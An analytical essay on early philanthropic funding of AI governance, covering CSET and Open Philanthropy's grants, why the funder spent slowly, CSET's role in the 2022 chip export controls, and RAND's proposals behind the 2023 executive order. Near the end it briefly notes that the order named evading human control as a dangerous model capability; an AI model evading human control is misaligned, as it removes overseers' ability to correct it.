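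It is harder to say how much CSET contributed to these appointments. Matheny had been a senior intelligence official before he founded the centre, and he might well have received a White House post without it. Sulmeyer, who became assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy under Biden, had already worked at the Pentagon and might well have been appointed without CSET too. Khan and Zwetsloot had shorter careers behind them, so CSET probably made more difference to theirs. CSET may also have helped people get posts through former colleagues. Matheny had worked with Buchanan there, so he already knew whom to ask when he needed someone for AI policy.

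### How the funder's reservations turned out

Open Philanthropy worried in 2019 that the grant might be premature, because advice on emerging technology is difficult to get right and the risks of advanced AI were still poorly understood. The worry proved largely unfounded for advice on chips, talent and Chinese technology, because officials were using CSET's research within two years. It was more justified for general-purpose models. CSET had relevant experts when ChatGPT appeared, but much of its practical work on governing such models came later. Even so, CSET could not have had 50 trained people ready in 2022 if Open Philanthropy had waited until the subject was better understood.

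The second reservation was that CSET, by drawing attention to AI and security, could bring about heavy government involvement in AI, particularly regulation, which might be harmful at that stage. This did not happen in the form the funder feared. At the end of 2023, the United States had no federal statute regulating the development of general-purpose models, and the promises companies had made that July were voluntary. The chip controls of October 2022 were a heavy government intervention, but they restricted trade with China rather than what American developers could build.

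The grant also risked encouraging an AI arms race, a danger that the funder described in its case for the grant but did not list among its reservations. The funder wanted officials to worry less about superiority and more about accidents and arms races, but the centre's most popular subject was competition with China. Not all of CSET's research seemed likely to encourage a race. In 2024 Sam Bresnick described serious obstacles to China's military use of AI, and other CSET staff studied AI failures and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. But in 2025 its China team was warning that the country was aggressively pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Nobody has measured whether CSET made American officials more careful or more competitive, and it may have done both.

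Open Philanthropy's third reservation was that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left a little over two years into the five-year grant. Open Philanthropy recommended the $38.92 million five months later, with Murdick in charge, so any reconsideration was brief or favourable. CSET kept growing under Murdick for at least two more years, which suggests it depended less on its founder than the funder had feared.

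### CSET in 2026

Toner was still interim director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026, and has since become permanent director. CSET's *Our Team* page now lists 49 resident staff, down from 63 full-time employees in 2023.

CSET's finances have changed more than its size. At the end of 2023 Murdick planned to diversify its funding, and CSET (2026) does not list Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, among the donors for 2025. The list covers only gifts made that year, so CSET may still have been spending earlier grants. The largest donors were Google's charitable arm and Craig Falls, who each gave at least $1 million. Apple gave between $15,000 and $99,999, and the chipmaker Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Danzig, whose report had helped to make the case for CSET, also gave a small amount. An advisory board that started in October 2025 includes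 Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce, and an employee of Anthropic.

China remains a central subject. In 2025 CSET's researchers examined nearly 3,000 contract awards to identify which companies were supplying AI to the Chinese military, and the chairman of the House committee on China gave the keynote at a conference based partly on the results. But domestic regulation and frontier AI now get more attention than they did in 2019. In 2025 three CSET analysts publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. That summer CSET held a workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, a subject Toner said was common among AI insiders but largely absent from policy discussions. For 2026 she planned to expand work on the security and governance of the most advanced systems, along with research on the American and Chinese technology industries, military uses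 of AI, and a new tool for tracking scientific progress.

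## How large was the field by 2020, and why was it not larger?

By the end of 2019 Open Philanthropy had made 20 grants that went at least partly to AI governance. Most of the money was for CSET, which was then less than a year old. The rest went to a few professors with research assistants, some projects at Washington think tanks, and part of the work of broader organisations such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Governments and AI ethics groups also built considerable capacity in those years, mostly for dealing with particular uses of AI. Open Philanthropy wanted to spend faster and said it could not find enough good grants, but it also had few staff to look for them.

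### The grants made before 2020

Open Philanthropy grouped its grants by the share of each that supported AI governance, and called the shares guesses. Of the 20 grants from 2015 to 2019, eight were more than 90% for governance, four were between 35% and 90%, and eight were below 35%. The table applies these shares to five of the grants, including the two largest.

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Share for governance | Weighted amount |
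| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSET | 2019 | $55 million | Over 90% | $49.5–55 million |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | 35–90% | $10.5–27 million |
| UCLA School of Law | 2017 | $1.54 million | Over 90% | $1.38–1.54 million |
| Oxford, for Allan Dafoe | 2018 | $0.43 million | Over 90% | $0.39–0.43 million |
| Yale, for Allan Dafoe | 2017 | $0.30 million | Over 90% | $0.27–0.30 million |

The weighted total is between $62 million and $84 million, and CSET makes up 63–81% of it. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from OpenAI. Without OpenAI, CSET's share rises to 96%. There is a good case for leaving OpenAI out, because it was developing AI itself, and general support for a developer does little to give governments independent advice. Including the 15 grants missing from the table would lower CSET's share somewhat, but eight of them were mostly for other things.

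CSET also had five years to spend its grant, so the field at the end of 2019 was much smaller than the total suggests.

The three university grants came to $2.27 million, about a twenty-fourth of what CSET received. The largest, described in Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, paid for a fellowship, research and meetings. Helen Toner, who later became CSET's director, investigated that grant for Open Philanthropy. Dafoe's work, which grew into GovAI, started with even less. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* records two gifts that paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences. Open Philanthropy then gave £323,646 for him to continue at Oxford, bringing the Yale and Oxford total to about $729,000.

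In 2020 the funder made 17 more grants, almost as many as in the previous five years combined, and 14 of them were more than 90% for governance. The recipients included RAND, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Center for a New American Security, all of which advise the American government, as well as the World Economic Forum and a security centre at Stanford. So the funder broadened its support well beyond CSET, but only two or three years before governments began asking for help with general-purpose AI.

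### Other funders and the number of people

Other donors were active early, though few of them concentrated on advanced AI. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, invited researchers to apply for grants. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the grants and called the invitation the first formal request for proposals in the field. The grants funded work on managing AI's economic effects and controlling autonomous weapons, as well as the technical safety research that most people now associate with them.

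The Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others announced a larger effort, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, in January 2017 with $27 million, about half of what CSET would receive two years later. It was based at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and its subjects included algorithms in criminal justice and the quality of online information. The Hewlett Foundation's grant for CSET's cybersecurity programme included work on the risk of accidents in cyber operations, a subject closer to Open Philanthropy's concerns than most of what other donors funded.

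The field also had few people, even counting the staff that GovAI and CSET were hiring. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, estimated in 2021 that only a few thousand people worldwide were primarily longtermist. He multiplied the effective altruism movement's roughly 6,500 active members by the 40% of respondents to a 2019 survey who had ranked the long-term future as the top cause, which gives 2,600 people. Most of them had no particular interest or experience in AI governance, so the number who could do the work was much lower. Muehlhauser thought the estimate might be too high or too low for several reasons.

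### What governments and AI ethics groups built

Some of the largest early efforts in AI policy owed little to this network. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had 15 members and its own staff. Its final report, in March 2021, ran to more than 700 pages and covered defence, skilled workers, computer chips and competition with China.

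The European Commission appointed its 52-member expert group in 2018. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a set of AI principles, and all 36 members and six other countries signed up to them. By the time the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its officials had worked on the subject for about three years and produced a draft law, while neither GovAI nor CSET had anything comparable.

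The AI ethics groups had a different emphasis. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 to study the social effects of AI, including discrimination, surveillance and changes to work. Whittaker and two AI Now colleagues, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, later advised the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency. In October 2022 the White House science office published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which reflected many of the same concerns. Its five principles, which were not legally binding, included protection from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative to automated systems.

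Very little of this dealt specifically with highly capable general models. The OECD principles applied to all AI systems, including such models, but had no provisions specific to them. The same is true of the blueprint, which called for developers to test systems before deploying them. Most duties in the Commission's 2021 proposal applied to systems intended for high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring. A model that can draft a contract, write software and answer medical questions has no single intended use, so it fitted that scheme badly, and negotiators later had to add rules for such models.

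The National Security Commission came closest among the official bodies. It recommended that the United States monitor progress towards more general AI and pay attention to whether such systems would stay in line with human goals, but this was a small part of a very long report. Some ethics researchers examined the technology behind ChatGPT directly. In March 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which criticised large language models for their energy use, the biases in their training data and the risk that readers would mistake fluent text for understanding. The paper covered harms that were already visible and did not try to work out how a government should test for or prevent a catastrophe.

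In 2023 governments could draw on a fair number of people who knew about AI policy, but far fewer who had thought about how to govern the most capable models. An estimate of what the philanthropic network could have added should focus mostly on that shortage, because more research on hiring algorithms or facial recognition would have added to work that others were already doing.

### Why the funder did not spend faster

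Muehlhauser said in 2021 that Open Philanthropy had struggled to spend as fast as it wanted on AI governance since it began making grants in the field in about 2015, because it had trouble finding enough grants that met its standard. He attributed the shortage to three bottlenecks.

One reason was a shortage of people who both shared the funder's long-run concerns and had the skills for governance work. As far as he knew, the vast majority of the AI governance grants had therefore gone to people who were not sympathetic to longtermism, some of whom had perhaps never heard of it.

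Funding such people works well if the funder can tell them what to aim for, but this funder didn't know. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with others who had been in the field for years, and found very little agreement about which were even good on balance. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would make a catastrophe more likely, and about whether anyone could make a superhuman system built with the methods of the time reliably share human values. He thought there might be less agreement in 2021 than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion. His colleagues working on pandemics had found it easier to agree on goals.

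Research might have settled some of this, but it was hard to delegate to outsiders. A researcher focused on the next ten years of AI regulation will approach a question differently from someone worried about human extinction, who may find the answer of little use. In a minority of cases, the research also risked spreading dangerous information.

The difficulties made each other worse. The funder could not spend well without either more insiders or clearer goals, and it needed insiders to clarify the goals.

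Disagreement about whether a grant would do good or harm made it much harder to justify. In Open Philanthropy's example, a 20% chance of harm doubled the cost of a unit of benefit from $25,000 to $50,000. Suppose a $1 million grant has a probability *p* of producing 100 units of benefit and a probability *q* of producing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is 100 × (*p* − *q*) units, so each unit costs $10,000 ÷ (*p* − *q*). With *p* at 40%, raising *q* from 20% to 30% doubles the cost again, to $100,000, and at 40% the grant has no expected benefit. A funder willing to spend up to, say, $40,000 a unit would make the grant if the only risk were failure, but would turn it down if there were also a 20% chance of harm.

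The same example shows why the funder spent money on working out its goals. If research could reveal in advance whether the grant would do harm, the funder could cancel it in those cases. It would then make the grant 80% of the time, at an average cost of $800,000, and still get an average of 40 units of benefit, or $20,000 a unit. The research could cost up to $1.2 million, more than the grant itself, before the cost per unit rose back to $50,000. No real study would give such a clear answer. Muehlhauser wrote that several people, including him, had been trying for years to get this kind of clarity, and that it was not obvious they were much better off.

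Uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm is a much stronger argument against campaigning for a particular law than against training people. Someone with ten years' experience in government can wait to see which policies look sensible before backing any. Muehlhauser similarly suggested that individuals build credibility and skills so that they could help once the right goals were clearer. Training can also do harm, since experts may give bad advice or go to work for the developers, but it commits the funder to less.

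### Were these good reasons?

One reader, who had worked on helping governments make long-term decisions, objected to the claim about goals at the time, replying to Muehlhauser that hardly anyone had tried to set intermediate ones. A serious attempt would have produced published lists of plausible goals, scenarios of the near future and tabletop exercises, and the reader had seen very little of this. People in the field, at places like GovAI and CSET, had repeatedly said that this kind of policy research was not happening and was a job for some other organisation. The reader also proposed a goal that seemed hard to object to, which was that people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions when they have to. One policy that followed from this goal was to make clear who is responsible when armed forces buy AI software.

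Muehlhauser agreed that little of this work was going on at any one time, but said that a fair amount had been done in private over the years and had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already agree with its conclusions. Even the goal of making governments better informed about AI lacked general support. Some people objected more because they doubted it would matter much than because they thought it harmful.

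I think the reader had the better of this exchange, at least on the second point.

Newcomers cannot learn from work that stays private, and officials cannot use it. The reader's goal is close to building policy capacity, which carries less risk of harm than pushing for any particular law. Governments wanted to be better informed in 2023, but that does not prove that more advice would have changed their decisions.

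The shortage of people is an even weaker reason, because earlier funding could have reduced it. GovAI already had far more applicants than fellowships in 2019. That year the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project in California that prepared people for technical work on AI safety. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the project had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. The project, now called MATS, trains cohorts of around 100 and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety and security.

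The funder picked out MATS as a success afterwards, and the program mostly trains technical researchers. A three-month fellowship also cannot produce someone with ten years' experience in a ministry. But CSET didn't need to wait for a new generation, because it hired dozens of people in under three years, many of them from government. Few of them needed to be longtermists to do useful work. CSET did need a founder like Jason Matheny, whom both the funder and the intelligence agencies trusted, and there may not have been many others like him.

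Expectations about timing gave the funder another reason for patience. In 2021 Muehlhauser guessed that, if there was a decisive period for AI this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. On that view, rushing to have experts ready by 2023 would have seemed unnecessary. But his range began only four years after he wrote, and building credibility over many years, as he advised, requires starting well ahead. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more (quoted in Berger 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, has since admitted that people who expected rapid progress predicted events more accurately than he did.

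The three bottlenecks also leave out the funder's own staff. Open Philanthropy noted in 2020 that its yearly spending on AI governance depended partly on how much staff time it could devote to the area. Its co-founder Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that in the early years the team was mostly building its capacity to give money away. The organisation was also new to the subject, having made AI risk a priority only in March 2015. Karnofsky wrote in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that his view of the risk's importance had changed fairly dramatically over several years. A funder with more grantmakers might have founded new organisations instead of waiting for proposals.

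### The funder's later view of its pace

Open Philanthropy's staff have since said several times that they moved too slowly, mostly in hiring. Claire Zabel ran the team that tried to bring more people into longtermist work, a job that one colleague had done part-time until early 2019. The team's commitments, which covered all longtermist causes and not only AI, rose from about $17 million in 2019 to $60 million in 2021. In her 2022 *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Zabel called it a mistake not to have hired more people sooner. She also thought she had asked grantees for too much information and should have argued harder for promising bets with little evidence. The team's research suggested that its earlier grants had mostly brought in good people at a reasonable rate, which supports the view that money could ease the shortage of people.

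Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, also admitted that the funder had too few staff to take up all the opportunities that appeared when interest in AI rose. This was because its grants for work on global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff in this area only doubled. A year later Berger wrote that the funder had also been too slow to spend on technical safety research, and blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier grants. It had committed roughly $50 million to this research in 2024.

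None of these admissions is about AI governance grants before 2020, and Coefficient Giving is mostly proud of its record in those early years. In an interview for *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said the early bets on AI had "aged really well". He thinks that without the funder's early work, fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help in 2023, and policymakers would have acted more slowly. Coefficient Giving still attributes the limits on its first AI grants to a lack of talent and strategic clarity, much as Muehlhauser did.

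He is judging his own organisation, which may have chosen its grants well and still spent too little. If early grants were as valuable as he believes, that is some reason to think the funder should have made more, unless it had already found all the good ones. Berger reached a similar conclusion about lead poisoning, another of the funder's causes. The funder had considered working on lead since 2019 but did not commit in earnest until 2023. He wrote that each decision to wait for more information had seemed reasonable, but together they caused a "painfully long delay".

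## Did the early institutions shape the chip export controls of October 2022?

Former CSET staff helped design the controls on chip exports to China that the United States announced on 7 October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT's release. The controls are the best test of what the early spending achieved while few people were paying attention to AI. CSET had recommended in its papers much of what the rules did about chipmaking equipment, but had advised against a broad ban on selling AI chips, which the rules also imposed. The government had its own reasons for restricting China's chip industry, and some controls would probably have come without CSET.

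### What the rules restricted

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, restricted sales of advanced chips, computers containing them and the equipment for making them.

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that a chip needed a licence if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition limited the rule to chips built to work together in the data centres that train and run large AI models, and excluded those in games consoles. Officials said they would presume against granting licences, so the rule was in practice a ban. It applied to every buyer in China, including civilian companies and American firms with data centres there.

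The controls also covered chips made outside the United States, because under the foreign direct product rule, American export law can apply to foreign goods made with American technology or software. Chinese companies could therefore no longer hire TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to make high-end AI chips they had designed.

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. The equipment controls applied to factories making logic chips (the kind that do calculations) at about 16 nm or below, and set separate limits for memory chips. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that China could still make older chips for washing machines and car airbags. The rules also cut off the components that Chinese firms would need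 to build advanced equipment themselves.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, from 12 October the rules also restricted what "US persons" could do for advanced chip factories in China. Ambrose (2022) noted in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* that the term covers green card holders as well as citizens. Chip factories often rely on the equipment makers' staff for repairs and advice, so the restriction could hurt a factory that already owned its machines.

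### The recommendations of 2019 to 2021

CSET took up export controls as soon as it was founded. In a January 2019 letter to the Commerce Department, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, it mentioned a study of AI exports already under way. GovAI researchers wrote about the subject that August in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019).

In February 2020, CSET published a detailed proposal, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020). It argued that controls on general AI software would fail because companies publish so much of it, and that chipmaking equipment was a much better target. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 94% of the equipment market, and a single company made the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light and cost $116 million each.

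Flynn thought that broad controls on chips would backfire unless equipment controls came first. When American controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer, China used processors of its own design. The machine became the fastest in the world, and the Chinese chip industry gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars in income.

In September 2020, Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, gave Congress the same advice about equipment. But *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce* (Matheny 2020) contains only one sentence on these controls, which cites a paper by Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn.

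In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) turned the idea into a set of options, with a flowchart for choosing between them. He wanted officials to deny licences to Chinese factories by default, because they typically approved them under case-by-case review. He also compared cut-offs for the controls. A limit at 28 nm would have affected a projected $7.5 billion of equipment sales to China in 2021, while a limit at 16 nm would have affected only $1.1 billion and still stopped China from adding advanced capacity. In March 2021, in *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China* (Khan, 2021), he urged the Senate to support tighter controls on equipment with allies.

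The National Security Commission on AI made similar recommendations that month. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan deny export licences by default for the two most advanced kinds of lithography machine. Its list of parts to control included light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers, the three that Khan had listed in January. Both documents also suggested working with Japan and the United Kingdom to control atomic layer etching tools if further controls were necessary. The overlap suggests that the commission used CSET's research or that both worked from the same material. Matheny belonged to both organisations, so the commission's support is not independent evidence for CSET's ideas, though it did give them official backing.

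### From the papers to the White House

The Wire China, a business magazine, interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025 about the origins of the controls. By 2021 Khan, Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had moved from CSET to the Biden administration. Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission, joined them. They had instructions to start on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, and they later extended the plan to AI chips. Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the policy because he got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, said CSET and the commission had been the most influential institutions outside government.

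The government was short of people who could work on export controls. According to NSCAI, by March 2021 the Commerce Department had not identified any emerging technologies to control under a 2018 law. The department's advisory committee of about 20 technical experts did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020.

The table compares Khan's January 2021 advice with the rules.

| Subject | CSET's advice | The rules of October 2022 |
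| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment for Chinese factories | Presume against licences below a cut-off, with options from 45 nm to 5 nm | Presumption against licences at about 16 nm and below |
| AI chips | Refuse military and abusive users, but let civilian companies buy | In effect, a ban on the most powerful chips for all buyers |
| Allies | Act together or not at all | The United States acted alone; Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow in January 2023 |
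| Chips made abroad with American technology | Use the foreign direct product rule sparingly, if allies will not cooperate | The rule applied to high-end AI chips from any country |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt existing ones that obey the controls | Licences case by case |
| Technical help | Control technical data, partly to stop foreign firms from repairing equipment | Restrictions on US persons |

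The papers and the rules agree fairly closely on equipment and differ most on AI chips. The commission, too, had wanted only to make sellers certify that their chips would not be used for human rights abuses and report their sales every quarter. CSIS attributed the tougher policy to the failure of an earlier, narrower one. The Obama administration had barred Intel from selling advanced processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but the centres got them through shell companies. Flynn had cited Intel's lost sales as an argument against broad chip controls, whereas CSIS saw the evasion as a reason to stop selling to anyone in China.

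The government addressed part of Flynn's objection by restricting chips and equipment together, which made it harder for manufacturers in China to replace the chips Nvidia could no longer sell there. CSET's work therefore helps explain why the government combined equipment controls with the chip ban, even though CSET's papers had not recommended the ban.

### What CSET's influence does not explain

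In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra himself traced the conflict over chips to President Trump's first term, when the government acted against ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese telecommunications companies. In 2019 the government required a licence for sales of American technology to Huawei, but suppliers avoided the restriction by shipping from other countries. In 2020 the government responded with the foreign direct product rule, which stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. It also restricted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced lithography machines.

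The legal method came from these measures. The Dutch had also stopped renewing a licence for the machines in 2019, before Flynn's paper appeared. McGuire told The Wire China that the Trump administration had shown that the US government had the tools to cut China off. The measures do not explain why the government went from restricting a few companies to restricting the whole country. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* shows that some controls already covered equipment sales to all Chinese buyers, but officials decided on licences case by case, so the presumption of denial that Khan recommended was a major change.

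The role of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, better explains the scale of the controls. The commission wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chips. In September 2022, Sullivan said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country needed as large a lead as possible. He also gave Chhabra's team the backing it needed. Biden wanted the controls to be narrow, but urged his staff to be aggressive about technological competition in general. The timing also depended on events outside CSET's control. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and China held large military exercises around Taiwan that August.

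Estevez had another reason for supporting the controls. He had spent decades at the Defense Department and objected to a foreign adversary using American technology to build weapons. According to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, he and Chhabra agreed on constraining China but argued constantly about how far to go. The White House wanted to restrict more items than Commerce did. Without Chhabra and his colleagues, the government might well have chosen narrower controls.

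Export controls also had support outside the network. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, called for export controls with allies. Layton (2020), in *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*, described three camps already debating equipment controls. Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Considering New Semiconductor Export Controls* (2020) reported interest in Congress that October. By August 2021, former national security officials were urging the Senate to restrict equipment, and senators from both parties seemed to agree, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Export Controls, CFIUS Resources Needed to Counter China* (2021). This suggests that a president could have restricted equipment without CSET, but it does not show who worked out the details.

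The equipment industry was less keen, and complained in *Revamping U.S. Export Controls to Benefit the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (3D InCites, 2021) that the arguments for letting American firms sell chips to China applied equally to equipment. The government eventually restricted sales of both.

### Did longtermists push for a new cold war?

Jacob Davis made a stronger claim about the network in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023). He argued that public documents showed longtermists had been key players in Biden's decision, motivated by fear of what authoritarian governments would do with advanced AI. He repeated the argument in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024).

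In the comments on an EA Forum linkpost of *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, one person thought the argument had some merit. Another objected to calling Eric Schmidt, the commission's chair, a longtermist, since he seemed to see AI much like the nuclear bomb, as something the United States should develop before its competitors. A third thought the label was fair because Schmidt had warned about AI's risks to humanity and his foundation funded effective altruist groups. Others doubted that this funding was significant. One commenter thought the case was substantially stronger for Matheny than for Schmidt. Another thought the label mattered less than whether longtermist warnings had led powerful people to do harm.

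Davis was largely right that CSET's people mattered, and what officials later told The Wire China supports him. The evidence that longtermism drove the policy is much weaker. Khan's paper was mostly about security, human rights and supply chains, though he proposed monitoring AI chips partly to prevent a race in which developers neglected safety, a common longtermist worry. Estevez and Sullivan gave military reasons for the controls. The harshest part of the controls also went against the published advice of Khan and Flynn, who had recommended letting Chinese companies buy chips for peaceful uses.

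### How strong is the causal case?

There is good evidence that former CSET staff changed the content of the equipment controls. They probably also sped up the controls, since they came into office with a plan. There is only weak evidence that CSET caused the United States to restrict China's chip industry at all. Trump had already begun to do so, and Sullivan wanted to go further. Much of the evidence about Chhabra's role comes from former officials, some of whom may want credit for the policy or for their colleagues.

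CSET's clearest contribution may have been paying Khan to study the chip supply chain in detail before the government needed someone who understood it.

The controls also suggest that prepared analysis is more useful when the people who wrote it are in office. Khan's paper proposed that, if the Dutch refused, the United States could restrict other kinds of equipment together with Japan. When neither country agreed in time, the administration began by restricting about 11 tools that only American companies made. Someone in government had to make that adjustment. This fits Allan Dafoe's view that most of the value of research lies in the people it trains, though in this case they gained much of their expertise by writing the papers. Even with them in office, the government dropped two of Khan's main cautions, on allies and civilian buyers. They also had a president who wanted to act and, unlike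 the officials who dealt with general-purpose models in 2023, a law that already covered what they wanted to do.

### What happened to the controls

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by designing slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800. The US government banned their sale to China in October 2023, and in December 2024 it added limits on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. The controls became negotiable under Trump's second administration. In August 2025, Trump let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again in return for 15% of the revenue, although the government also tightened some equipment rules that month.

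Controls on AI chips and equipment were still in force in 2026, but their future was uncertain. CSET reported on staff shortages and shifting policy at the bureau, and on a bipartisan bill to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its researchers were also studying how to catch smugglers by checking where chips had ended up.

People still disagree about whether the controls have worked. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that they were one of the most powerful tools the United States has in its competition with China, and he wanted stronger ones. Feith, a former White House technology official, also argued in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that the controls preserved American advantages. Ball (2025) told Congress that the equipment controls had large gaps and that the wisdom of the chip controls was in dispute.

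*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compared the chip export controls with the Cold War controls on the Soviet Union. The Cold War controls kept expanding, which weakened enforcement and encouraged allies to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026) argued that the chip controls had created a Chinese rival. Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. That growth fits Flynn's warning about chip controls but does not prove that the controls caused it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that China had been pursuing leadership in chips as a national policy since 2014.

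The record on equipment is also mixed. CSET found that Chinese toolmakers kept gaining market share in 2025, but that lithography was still one of their weakest areas. Khan had expected this in 2021, when he wrote that China's best prospects were in equipment other than lithography.

Even if the controls slowed China down, they may not have made the world safer. They may have kept some AI capabilities from the Chinese military, but they worsened relations between the US and China, and China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. Open Philanthropy had feared an arms race, and nobody has shown whether the controls made one more or less likely.

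## What part did the early network play in the American response of 2023?

The early network's clearest effect was on the reporting rules for large AI models in President Biden's executive order. Jason Matheny, who had left the White House to run RAND, proposed similar rules to Congress six months before the order, and RAND staff reportedly gave the White House draft text. The network also had fellows in important congressional offices and witnesses at hearings, but Congress passed no law on frontier AI.

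Public records document some of these links, and others rest on press reports. A few are inferences based only on timing, similar wording or the jobs people held.

### RAND's proposals to Congress

RAND's ideas became much more specific in the spring of 2023. On 8 March, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) advised senators only to consider a regulatory framework for AI and a way to track where powerful computing hardware went and what people used it for. It gave no figures and named no law.

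In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. In June, he repeated the proposal to the House science committee in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), with an example threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure that the executive order used four months later. In September, his colleague Alstott (2023) used the same figure in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* and also asked for independent reviews that could hold back an unsafe model.

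| Date in 2023 | Source | Computing cluster | Training run | What it asked for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 March | Matheny | No figure | No figure | Consider tracking hardware |
| 19 April | Matheny | Over 1,000 AI chips | Over 10²⁷ bit operations | Reports, under the Defense Production Act |
| 22 June | Matheny | Over 1,000 AI chips | Over 10²⁶ operations | Reports |
| 19 September | Alstott | Over 10,000 AI chips | Over 10²⁶ operations | Reports on clusters; security rules and independent reviews for models |
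| 30 October | White House | 10²⁰ operations a second | Over 10²⁶ operations | Reports, under the Defense Production Act |

The April threshold is numerically ten times the June one, but it is measured in bit operations, which are a smaller unit. If a calculation with 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, 10²⁷ bit operations is about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations, slightly less than the June figure.

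Other think tanks wanted similar policies. In July, CNAS (2023) advised the White House science office to track data centres that could produce frontier models, set minimum cybersecurity standards for them and have them check who was using large amounts of computing power. CNAS had received money from Open Philanthropy in 2020, so its support was not independent. The September hearing did not provide independent support either. The three witnesses were Alstott, Dewey Murdick of CSET and Gregory Allen of CSIS (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-136*, 2023), and Open Philanthropy had funded all three of their organisations.

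The idea of checking cloud customers partly predated Biden's order, which built on an order President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services.

### What the executive order required

The reporting rules applied to "dual-use foundation models". The White House defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

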